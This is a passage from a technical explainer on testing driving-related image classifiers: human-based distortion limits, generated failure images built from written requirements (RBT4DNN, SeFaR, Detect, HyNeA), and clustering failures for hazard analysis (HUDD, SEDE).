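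The test can also miss a small drop in human accuracy. Suppose the 5,000 answers for one transformation are split into 20 groups of 250, and people recognise 95% of the originals. Accuracy in a group would have to fall below about 93% before the test detected a difference. The classifier, however, is not allowed to lose any accuracy within the limit. Hu and colleagues concede that human performance may seem too hard to match, but they keep the requirement to make the comparison fair.

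The limits apply only to images similar to those used to measure them. For the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-10, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues expect that engineers could reuse limits for road scenes photographed in the same area with cameras of the same quality. As evidence, they drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and got the same human curves as with the full set. This evidence is weak because each subset contains most of the full set.

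A carmaker would therefore probably have to repeat the experiment with its own pictures, and software can't yet replace the human viewers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements of contrast, colourfulness and overall preference with those of six models that process both images and text. None of the models consistently matched people on all three.

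### From a noisy photograph to a verdict

Suppose a program adds Gaussian noise to a photograph of a car and the result has a VIF of 0.30. The visual change is 0.70, which is below the limit of 0.91, so the program includes the picture in the test. It runs the classifier on the original and the noisy version and records whether each label is right. If the VIF were 0.05, the change would be 0.95 and the program would leave the picture out.

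Hu and colleagues did this for ResNet50 with 200 random batches of 50 photographs. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy versions. The shortfall Δm was 0.0045, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a classifier has to satisfy

Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

ResNet50 fails both requirements. The sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145 for the first and 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085 for the second.

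With this standard deviation, ResNet50 could not have passed the first test, because its accuracy on noisy images would have had to be 100.5%, one percentage point higher than on the originals. The shortfall is smaller than its standard deviation, so the noise may not have lowered accuracy at all. "Fail" means that the researchers could not confirm a pass. That is a sensible burden of proof for a safety case, but they would need larger batches to tell a good classifier from a poor one.

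### Thirteen classifiers and two benchmarks

The researchers checked 13 classifiers, most of them specially trained to cope with distorted images. None met the requirements with 95% confidence. For the ImageNet classifiers, accuracy within the human limits was only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower than on the original images, so the strictness of the test may explain many of these failures. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the gap was 0.8 to 8 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

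Developers usually test for such distortions with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two benchmarks that apply each distortion at five preset strengths. These strengths don't match the range that people tolerate. In CIFAR-10-C, the strongest JPEG compression is still below the human limit. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 98.7% accuracy on the benchmark's compressed images but 95.2% over the range that people tolerate, so the error rate was almost four times as high. For brightness, both benchmarks exceed the human limit and include pictures that people also get wrong.

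Hu and colleagues also report that their check changes the ranking of the classifiers, but some of those results are doubtful. In their table, compression lowers the accuracy of the RLAT network from 99.3% to 94.4%, a loss of 4.9 points, yet changes only 2.3% of its labels. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of labels that change, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

Emergency braking also depends on where an object is. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso et al., 2023) therefore splits object detection into locating an object and classifying it once located, with a separate human-based requirement for each. A detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task. Two detectors of people had the same average precision, 0.39, but one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. If the car should brake for any obstacle,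 whatever its label, the second detector might be the better choice.

### What the average hides

People may stop seeing a white lorry against a bright sky at a visual change of 0.4, but still see a black car at 0.95. Under an average limit of 0.87, the classifier would have to recognise lorries that people miss, but would be allowed to miss cars that people can see.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that human errors depend most on the particular image when distortion is moderate. Different people then tended to fail on the same pictures, and often gave the same wrong answer. Under severe distortion, the errors varied more from person to person. Engineers could in principle set separate limits for pictures that are hard for everyone, but five viewers per image are too few for this. If 80% of people recognise the car in a picture, there is still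 a 33% chance that all five viewers will recognise it.

A classifier can also be as accurate as people and still miss things that they see. Researchers measure the overlap between two sets of errors with error consistency,

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a classifier each get 90% of images right. By chance, they would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. A κ of 0.4 means that they match on 89.2%. On half of the remaining 10.8%, the person is right and the classifier wrong, so more than half of the classifier's errors concern objects that the person recognised.

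In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured κ values from 0 to 0.4 between people and various networks. But a low value is not always a defect, because κ necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100% (*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, 2026).

### Where machines now see better

Since 2022, the best networks have matched human accuracy on many distorted images. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the human experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 distortions and 16 categories. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change. Under Gaussian noise, however, the three best were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Several types of noise affected people about equally but affected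 the networks differently, so a network can pass with one type and fail with another that looks the same to a person.

For *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, because networks trained on pictures from the web have already seen blur and noise. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds in a dark laboratory. The best network was far more accurate than the best person on three of the distortions and about as accurate on the other three.

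In other recent tests, networks still fall short of people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people with 17 networks built to withstand small worst-case changes. The networks agreed with people on 61 to 73% of the images, while agreement among people set a ceiling of at least 86%. The task in *GestaltBench* (2026) is to combine local cues into a whole figure. Three current models, including GPT-5.5, recognised at most 30% of 60 targets. People recognised 67%, but only two people took that version of the test. Such puzzles are far removed from recognising a stopped car on a motorway, but they give us reason not to assume that a network sees as people do just because it copes with frost.

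### Eyes, cameras and the driver's task

The participants in Hu's experiment looked at digital pictures, so they saw the same pixels as the classifier. The experiment therefore measured how well people interpret a camera image, not how well they see the road. If low sun saturates the camera, the stopped car may disappear from the picture even though a driver could still see it. The viewers would then fail too, so the limit would be low and the classifier would not be required to recognise the car.

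The 200-millisecond viewing time may also make the limits too lenient. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* reports that people recognise images with altered colour, blur or noise more accurately when they have more time, and a driver approaching a stopped car usually has longer than 200 milliseconds. In one dashcam recording analysed in *CoSafe*, a researcher going through the recording frame by frame could clearly see a pedestrian well before the car's detector first registered them, although this is an easier task than spotting a pedestrian while driving.

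In the dark, human sight can be too low a standard. Drivers have trouble spotting pedestrians on unlit roads, and a classifier that misses a pedestrian no driver could have seen still meets that standard. Other sensors may do better. *From Light Pulses to Selective Enhancement* describes event cameras, which respond to changes in brightness at each pixel. Their dynamic range is above 120 decibels, which means the brightest light they can handle is over a million times as bright as the darkest.

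Hu and colleagues treat human performance as the minimum, so engineers using their method can still demand more. Global rules adopted in June 2026 similarly require automated driving as a whole to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A competent driver who can't see far ahead slows down, so a car whose classifier only matches human sight could still fall short of that standard if it keeps its speed. For an emergency brake that has to work on unlit roads, engineers would do better to start from the stopping distance. At 100 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s² after half a second's delay, a car needs about 69 metres to stop, so its sensors have to detect a pedestrian at that distance even if a person couldn't.

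## Realistic failure images generated from written requirements

The blur and frost in Hu's experiment affect a whole photograph, but they can't turn a car into a lorry or make the car green, as AI image generators can. Developers of test methods use these generators to change what a picture shows, such as the weather or the type of vehicle ahead, instead of altering individual pixels. In the newest methods, the engineer describes the change in words.

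When images are generated from written requirements, each failure comes with a description that a safety engineer can use, such as "green vehicle ahead". But the image may not match the description.

### Searching a latent space

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tests a photograph generator that takes 128 numbers and returns a picture with 150,528 pixel values. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. Because the model learned from real pictures, a small step in this space tends to change an object's style, pose or colour, and the result usually still looks like a picture of something recognisable.

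Maryam and colleagues search the space with a genetic algorithm:

1. The program generates an image from a latent vector and checks that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. It makes 25 variants of the vector by adding a little random noise to each number.
3. It generates an image from each variant and computes the classifier's probability for the expected label minus its highest probability for any other label.
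4. It keeps the variants with the lowest results, combines parts of them into new vectors and adds noise again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a result falls below zero, which means that the label has changed, or until it has done 250 rounds.

If the classifier gives "stopped car" 0.60 and "clear road" 0.30, the difference is 0.30. If a later variant gets 0.45 and 0.50, the difference is −0.05 and the search ends.

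The program takes the expected label from the starting image, as the Oxford methods do, but does not limit how many pixels may change, so the step that makes the classifier output "clear road" may also have removed the car. In Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, the search moves an image's latent vector directly towards images of another class, for example from an 8 towards a 9. Duan and colleagues therefore treat a changed label as a sign of instability, not a definite error.

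### Diffusion models and text prompts

Many current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A text prompt, such as "a green lorry on a motorway", can guide every step. An editing model also takes an existing picture and changes it according to the prompt.

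An engineer can use a prompt to ask for a particular situation instead of searching the latent space for it, and can therefore start from a written requirement.

### Requirements with a precondition and a postcondition

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tests networks against requirements of the form "If [precondition], then the network shall [postcondition]". Its main example is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate the car.

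The postcondition is easy to check because the network outputs an acceleration, which must not be above zero. The precondition has the usual problem that no formula describes a vehicle in the same lane, so RBT4DNN generates images from the precondition's wording instead. The prompt therefore stands in for a specification, and it is reliable only if the generator follows it.

A written requirement can be useful without fully defining the right answer. For example, one of the 23 requirements in the study allows any of 59 bird labels for an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. The classifier may therefore label a hen as a pelican, but not as a dog.

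The 10-metre rule is likewise weaker than the law it comes from, Virginia's ban on following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues chose a distance shorter than the two-second rule requires, and they forbid accelerating within that distance but do not require braking. Any violation of the 10-metre rule should therefore also violate the law. This holds only above 18 km/h, the speed at which a car covers 10 metres in two seconds. In a slow queue, a driver 10 metres behind the next car can accelerate gently without breaking the two-second rule, and a single image does not show the speed.

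RBT4DNN generates its tests in four steps:

1. It labels the training images with terms from a glossary, such as "in the same lane". For the driving images, it derives the terms from a graph of the objects in the scene. For photographs of animals, it puts yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text together.
2. It selects the training images that satisfy the precondition.
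3. It uses them to fine-tune Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, by training a small set of additional weights.
4. It generates new images with the precondition as the prompt, runs the network on them and checks the postcondition.

The fine-tuning was necessary because the original Flux model produced road scenes that did not match the training images. Some had cars driving in the opposite direction, and the camera height varied.

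A test suite like this can show that a network violates a requirement, but the generated scenes differ in many ways at once, so the cause of a failure remains unclear.

### How SeFaR varies a scene

To find causes, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, change one feature of a picture at a time. The researchers work at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and NASA's Ames Research Center. Their method, SeFaR, starts with a picture for which the network meets the requirement and varies features that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. The property they test is

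for every image x and every irrelevant feature f: (pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x))) ⇒ (pre(x′) ⇒ post(N(x′)))

Here N is the network, x′ is the image after an edit to feature f, and ⇒ means "implies". In words, if the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one.

An implication is false only if its precondition is true and its postcondition is false, so an edit that accidentally removes the vehicle ahead, making the precondition false, can't violate the formula. But the published algorithm checks only the postcondition, on the assumption that every edit preserves the precondition. It would therefore count such an image as a failure if the network accelerated.

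The engineer lists the irrelevant features in a set of trees, which run from general to specific. Part of the tree for the driving example looks like this:

- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

"Or" allows any combination of the features in brackets, while "xor" allows at most one, since a vehicle can't be both a truck and a bus. The underscore leaves room for features that the engineer didn't think of. The engineer also has to leave out features that matter to the requirement. For example, if the rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, an edit that turns the bus into a saloon car means the rule no longer applies.

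SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. It selects features to vary, beginning at the top of the trees.
2. An editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, changes the selected feature in each picture ten times. ChatGPT writes the prompt from a template, together with a "negative prompt" that lists unwanted changes.
3. The program runs the network on the edited pictures and stores every failure with its original.
4. A vision-language model compares the two pictures in each pair and lists the differences. This is visual question answering: the program asks the model about the features in the tree and then about any other changes.
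5. Another model converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings end up close together. A clustering algorithm can then group "Blue", "blue" and "Dark Blue" as one feature.
6. The most common features become candidates for the next round. SeFaR drops features that caused no failures, gives low priority to those that caused few, and goes deeper into the tree for the rest.

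In the driving example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle ahead. The analysis pointed to colour and type, so the next rounds varied these separately. Those rounds led to green, blue and teal, although teal was not in the original tree.

The repeated rounds matter because step 4 examines only failures. The "blue" group covered 69% of the pairs, but if the editing model often makes vehicles blue, blue will also be common among the pictures the network handles correctly. Only a new round that turns the vehicle blue and changes nothing else can show how often blue leads to a failure.

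### Green cars and dust storms

The driving network computes a steering angle and an acceleration from a single image. For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues took 100 pictures that the network handled correctly and made ten edits per feature, which gives 1,000 tests. The driving pictures came from the RBT4DNN generators, which had learned from images of the CARLA driving simulator. These are some of the results:

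| Requirement | Edited feature | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle within 10 m, same lane: do not accelerate | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | Truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Leftmost lane, not at a junction: do not steer left | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Both | 51.3% |
| Big rocks on Mars: detect them | Dust storm | 2.4% |

The result for green vehicles is the most convincing. The same editing model produced the blue vehicles, which caused less than a third as many failures. Any edit can leave traces that confuse a network, but such traces alone are unlikely to explain this difference. The network may link green areas with green traffic lights, at which cars accelerate. Engineers could test this by adding a green road sign instead of a green car.

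Any acceleration above zero counts as a failure, whatever the size of the error. The network from the RBT4DNN study, which SeFaR reused, had a mean squared error of 0.331 for acceleration. That is a typical error of almost 0.6 on the network's output scale, so an output close to zero can easily end up on the wrong side of that threshold. A car that speeds up barely noticeably for one frame is much less of a hazard than one that accelerates hard towards the vehicle ahead.

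Some of the requirements also forbid good driving. One forbids steering left in the leftmost lane, even though a car has to do so on a left-hand bend. The network failed over 90% of the tests for this requirement when the editing model replaced the whole background. Another requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is close ahead, even if it is already at the speed limit. Analysts should check whether the network's output would have been wrong on that road before they enter such a failure in a hazard analysis.

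On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This figure excludes combinations in which the first, general edits caused no failures, such as a new background in the tests of the 10-metre rule, so the average failure rate across everything the team tried was lower.

For the Mars example, the researchers trained a network to mark big rocks in greyscale pictures from NASA's rovers. Artificial strong winds and sun glare caused no failures, and artificial dust storms caused a few. The picture collection contains no dust storms, so generating some is useful, but no one can compare the result with a real storm seen through the same cameras. If the dust hides the rock completely, "no rock" may even be a fair description of the picture. The rock is still a danger to the rover, so the sensible response might be to stop driving in dust storms instead of retraining the network.

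### Two other methods: Detect and HyNeA

SeFaR needs an engineer to suggest features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, which starts from the image generator instead. Detect uses StyleGAN, a type of generator in which 9,088 numbers, called channels, control the image. Many channels mainly affect one visible trait, such as the lighting or the shape of the eyebrows in a portrait.

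Detect uses gradients to find the channels with the most influence on the tested network's score for a label, then changes them one by one. If the score drops by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the original picture with the changed one and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a network that detects glasses, removing the glasses is relevant and raising the eyebrows is not. After a relevant change, Detect searches for the point where the label flips. An irrelevant change with a large effect shows that the network relies on something it should ignore.

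Chen and colleagues compared two networks that detect glasses with 99.7% and 99.2% accuracy. They counted influential changes, leaving out channels that mattered for only one picture. Despite their similar accuracy, the networks differed in which changes influenced them. In the first, a ResNet50, 329 of 415 such changes (79%) concerned the glasses. In the second, a vision transformer, only 55 of 168 (33%) did, and the others included changes to the lighting and the width of the face.

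The traits that influenced a car detector included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. Here the researchers treated every change as irrelevant because the generator draws only cars. This assumption fails if a change distorts the car beyond recognition.

HyNeA, from Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, adds a control network to a diffusion model. Each layer of the control network adds a correction to the corresponding layer of the diffusion model:

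output = diffusion layer + γ · control layer

The corrections start at zero, so the model first generates an ordinary picture. HyNeA then uses gradients to adjust the control network until the tested network gives a chosen wrong label. A second term in the objective penalises differences from the first picture. HyNeA keeps the diffusion model fixed and trains the control network from scratch for every test. It therefore needs no examples of earlier failures, but it needs access to the tested network's gradients.

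Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA produced 20 to 100% more relevant failures than two older generators, Mimicry and GIFTbench. On ImageNet photographs, HyNeA produced the intended wrong label every time. GIFTbench also changed the label every time, but in 75 to 84% of cases the new label was not the intended one. In road scenes, HyNeA changed the labels of all the detections it targeted, compared with 72% for GIFTbench. HyNeA ran the tested network about 25 times per photograph, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, but the two took similar time because each HyNeA run requires far more computation.

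In a hazard analysis, being able to describe the failures matters more than finding many of them. SeFaR produces a named condition such as "green vehicle", and Detect produces a channel whose effect a person can usually put into words. HyNeA produces an image that looks much like the original but gets a different label, and the engineer still has to work out why the label changed.

### Valid images and preserved labels

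A misclassified generated image counts as a failure image only if it is valid and still has its intended label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid image as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. An image can meet this definition and still look unrealistic. For a safety analysis, the situation in the image must also be possible within the operational design domain.

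Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge misclassified images from five generators, including DeepXplore and SINVAD. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but many valid images no longer matched their original label. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images still matched on average. People accepted 90% of SINVAD's house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, a 5. In the other 91%, the classifier's changed output may well have been correct.

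Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of check with 364 people and newer generators. They compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family that includes StyleGAN, with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two people judged each misclassified image, and an image counted as valid only if both considered it so. With the larger of two step sizes, the results were as follows:

| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid, label kept |
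|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

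In total, 162 of the 429 images from the diffusion model (38%) and 129 of the 432 from the GANs (30%) were confirmed classifier errors. The diffusion model did much better on photographs than on digits. This is encouraging for road scenes, although a road junction is a more complex subject than a pizza in the middle of a picture.

Human viewers judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. Only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was only fair, and they did not judge the road scenes.

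Test developers can make images more valid by pulling latent vectors towards the average. The formula for this truncation is

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w is the latent vector, w̄ is the average vector and ψ lies between 0 and 1. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried several values of ψ on handwritten digits. Without truncation (ψ = 1), people accepted 11 of 25 images that had already passed an automatic screening. With ψ = 0.6, they accepted 20 of 25. The images also became more alike, with a measure of their diversity falling from 0.194 to 0.152. This is an awkward trade for safety engineers, since the rare scenes they are looking for are far from average.

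### When one AI model judges another's tests

Invalid pictures are more common among reported failures than among generated pictures as a whole. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures that should all show a stopped car, and 50 of them do not. A network that recognises 98% of stopped cars misses 19 of the other 950. If it correctly outputs "clear road" for the 50 bad pictures, the program reports 69 failures, of which 50 (72%) are not errors. A more accurate network would raise this proportion, because it would make fewer real errors.

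This is why a high overall share of valid pictures is only mildly reassuring. In the SeFaR experiments, other AI models classified 93.4% of the edited pictures as satisfying the precondition. If all the remaining 6.6% were among the 16.3% of tests that failed, they would account for roughly 40% of the failures. Mozumder and colleagues report the share of valid pictures among all the edited pictures, but the share among the failures would be more informative.

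The classifiers used to check the pictures also make mistakes. Those used for the driving pictures had an average accuracy of 94.5%, but they accepted only 71.4% of the pictures in which the density of trees was edited. The researchers looked at samples and concluded that the pictures were fine and the classifiers were wrong. But they also mention that the green light the requirement depends on is not clearly visible in some of the original pictures, and it is unreasonable to expect the network to respond to a light that a person can't see.

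A vision-language model answered a yes-or-no question about whether each Mars picture met the precondition, and it accepted 99.7% of them. If it tends to answer "yes" for any rocky landscape, it will also accept pictures in which dust has hidden the rock, and these are the most likely to be among the 2.4% of failures.

Older automatic judges had similar weaknesses. Riccio and Tonella examined two that reconstruct each image and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. Their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases overall. They rejected about two thirds of the digits from DeepXplore, mostly because the background was not completely black, although people could read most of these digits. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including SINVAD pictures that people described as showing no real object. The judges had learned to reconstruct almost any combination of shapes and textures.

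Using the same judge to label training and test images can hide the judge's errors. Chen and colleagues retrained the ResNet50 on generated pictures that a vision-language model had relabelled, and its accuracy on other generated pictures rose from 93.5% to 100%. The vision-language model had also labelled those test pictures, so the perfect score shows only that the network's predictions match that model's labels, including any that are wrong. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%, so the retraining did no measurable harm there.

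At SeFaR's average rate, 1,000 tests produce 163 failures, which a person can check in about half an hour by spending ten seconds on each. They should judge the image without seeing the prompt or the network's output, since either could suggest an answer.

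## From failure images to hazard-triggering events in in-car cameras

To use failure images in a hazard analysis, a safety engineer needs to know what condition they share and how often it occurs on the road. A set of 1,580 misclassified pictures of drivers' heads doesn't provide this information, even after people have confirmed that the failures are genuine. SeFaR searches for shared features by editing generated pictures. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg instead started from the errors a network had already made on its test set.

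The researchers worked with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems. IEE is developing a system that uses a camera on the instrument panel to determine where the driver is looking. If the system's network outputs "straight ahead" when the driver has turned towards the back seat, the car may fail to warn a distracted driver.

The method HUDD groups failure images that probably have the same cause. A second method, SEDE, builds on HUDD by describing each group with a rule, such as the head being turned more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle being above 45 degrees.

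### Grouping errors by the neurons behind them

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, which groups failure images by the neurons that contributed most to each wrong output. Comparing pixels could group the images by face or background, which may have nothing to do with the error.

To measure this, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The procedure starts with the score of the label that the network chose and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron i receives a share of the relevance R of every neuron k that it feeds into:

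R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_j z_jk) · R_k

For simple layers, z_ik is the output of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k, counting only positive weights. If k has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.2. A layer's heatmap consists of the relevance scores of all its neurons. In one layer of the head-pose network, a heatmap has 169 × 256 entries.

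HUDD then forms what the researchers call root-cause clusters:

1. It computes a heatmap of every layer for each failure image and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each layer, it computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. It starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters.
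4. It chooses the number of clusters for each layer.
5. It keeps the clusters from the layer where they are most compact.

The fourth step needs a compromise, because distances within clusters keep falling as the number of clusters rises, and reach zero when every image has its own. HUDD uses a weighted average

W = (1/n) · Σ_j D_j · |C_j| / |C|

where n is the number of clusters, D_j is the average distance between images in cluster j, and |C_j| / |C| is that cluster's share of all failure images. It then looks for the "knee", the point after which more clusters hardly lower W. If W were 0.50, 0.30, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 clusters, HUDD would choose about 15. The same number W decides between layers. This gives an advantage to layers with many clusters, because the formula divides by n even though the shares already add up to 1.

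An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common. With five images per cluster, this is far less work than looking at every failure:

| Task | Failure images | Clusters | Share to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
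| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |

The gaze network sorts pictures of eyes into eight directions, such as "top left". In some of its clusters, the pupil was barely visible, and in others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. One cluster showed eyes looking at the middle, for which the network had no label. More training images could help with the borderline cases, but engineers would have to add a ninth label for eyes looking at the middle.

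Clustering can also reveal rare conditions that accuracy alone doesn't show. The simulator that produced the eye pictures sampled head angles evenly between fully left and fully right, so very few pictures showed a head at either extreme. A network could fail on all of those pictures and still have high accuracy.

### Whether a cluster has a single cause

The first three networks and the landmark network used simulated images, so the researchers could look up the settings behind each one. For three of these networks, they listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two labels. They considered a cluster to have a plausible cause if one of these settings varied at least 50% less within it than among all failure images and had an average close to a listed value. This was true of 13 of 15 clusters for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose, and 8 of 14 for open or closed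 eyes.

The test is fairly lenient. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a border counted as close, so half of all possible angles qualify.

A later study, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), used failures with known causes. The researchers took pictures that six networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by drawing masks or sunglasses on faces, or by blurring or darkening the pictures. They then mixed the altered pictures with ordinary failures and tried 99 ways of clustering them.

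A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same known cause. Methods based on heatmaps or on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, had a median purity of 65%. The best method reached about 95%. It describes each image with a network trained on ordinary photographs, reduces the description to two numbers, and groups images whose numbers are close together.

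Heatmaps probably do badly here because blur and darkness affect the whole picture. One blurred picture may also have a shadow on the mouth and another a shadow on the eyes. The neurons that matter most then differ between the two pictures, so HUDD may put them in different clusters.

The chance that five randomly chosen images all have the main cause is only 12% at a purity of 65%, rising to 77% at 95%. Attaoui and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which analysts could identify the causes from five random images per cluster, but that study used SAFE, which groups images by their visual features. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which introduced SAFE, shows a head-pose cluster in which a hidden eye is the plausible cause.

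The 95% may be too optimistic for subtler causes. A method that compares visible features has a good chance of grouping pictures with a mask or heavy blur, because these are easy to see. It may be worse at grouping pictures where the gaze is close to the border between two labels, because a gaze one degree from the border looks much like a gaze ten degrees away.

### Searching a simulator for similar failures

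Even in a pure cluster, an engineer might notice that all the heads face left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method for finding such combinations. SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs and recreates their conditions in a simulator. Simulated pictures have exact values for head angle, lamp position and other settings, which photographs usually lack.

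SEDE runs three evolutionary searches for each cluster. Each search maintains a population of 25 pictures, each stored as a list of simulator settings. It combines and alters the lists, renders the new pictures and keeps the ones with lower scores on a fitness function.

The first search looks for varied pictures that belong to the cluster. SEDE finds the cluster's most central photograph, called the medoid, and measures how far a simulated picture's heatmap is from it. It divides this distance by the cluster's radius, the distance from the medoid to the farthest photograph. The fitness is

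F₁ = 1 − distance to the nearest other picture, if the picture is inside the cluster (scaled distance from the medoid ≤ 1)

F₁ = scaled distance from the medoid, otherwise

The distance in the first line compares simulator settings, not heatmaps. Suppose the radius is 0.10. A picture 0.25 from the medoid has a fitness of 2.5, and moving it closer improves its fitness. A picture 0.08 from the medoid is inside the cluster, so its fitness is at most 1 and improves only if its settings become less like those of its nearest neighbour. Once all 25 pictures are inside, a new picture replaces the one most similar to it if the swap makes the set more varied.

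Variety matters because a search can get stuck on an accidental feature. If all 25 pictures showed people with blue eyes and heads turned by 45 degrees, the rule might include blue eyes even if eye colour had no effect on the network. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, got stuck in this way. With the more detailed simulator, its average diversity was 0.004 after 200 hours, compared with 0.151 for SEDE's algorithm, PaiR. DeepNSGA-II, a variant designed to produce varied results, reached 0.153, but fewer of its pictures belonged to the clusters.

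The second search looks for a failing picture close to each of the 25 representatives. Its fitness function has four levels, so that even the worst picture on one level is at least as good as any on the level above it in this table:

| Simulated picture | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Outside the cluster | 3 + scaled distance from the medoid |
| Inside, but closer to a different representative | 2 + distance to its own representative |
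| Closest to its own representative, correct output | 1 + a term that falls as the network's uncertainty rises |
| Closest to its own representative, wrong output | Distance to its own representative |

For each failing picture, the third search looks for the closest picture that the network classifies correctly. This picture may lie outside the cluster, since the cluster may contain no correctly classified pictures. If the network fails with the head at 52 degrees and succeeds at 50 degrees, with everything else nearly the same, the angle at which it starts to fail is probably between the two.

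### From pictures to a rule

A rule-learning algorithm called PART then receives the settings of the failing and passing pictures. It finds a condition that separates some of them, removes the pictures it covers and repeats this with the rest. One published example for head pose gives this list, which applies in order:

1. If the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side, the output is wrong.
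2. Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34 degrees, the output is correct.
3. Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30, the output is wrong.
4. Otherwise, if it is tilted 60 degrees or less, the output is correct.
5. In all remaining cases, the output is wrong.

SEDE joins the cases with a wrong output into a single expression and adds the range of any setting that PART left out. For example, if every failing picture shows a driver looking up by more than 10 degrees, the passing pictures probably do too, because the search kept them similar. PART would therefore ignore this setting, although it may be part of the cause.

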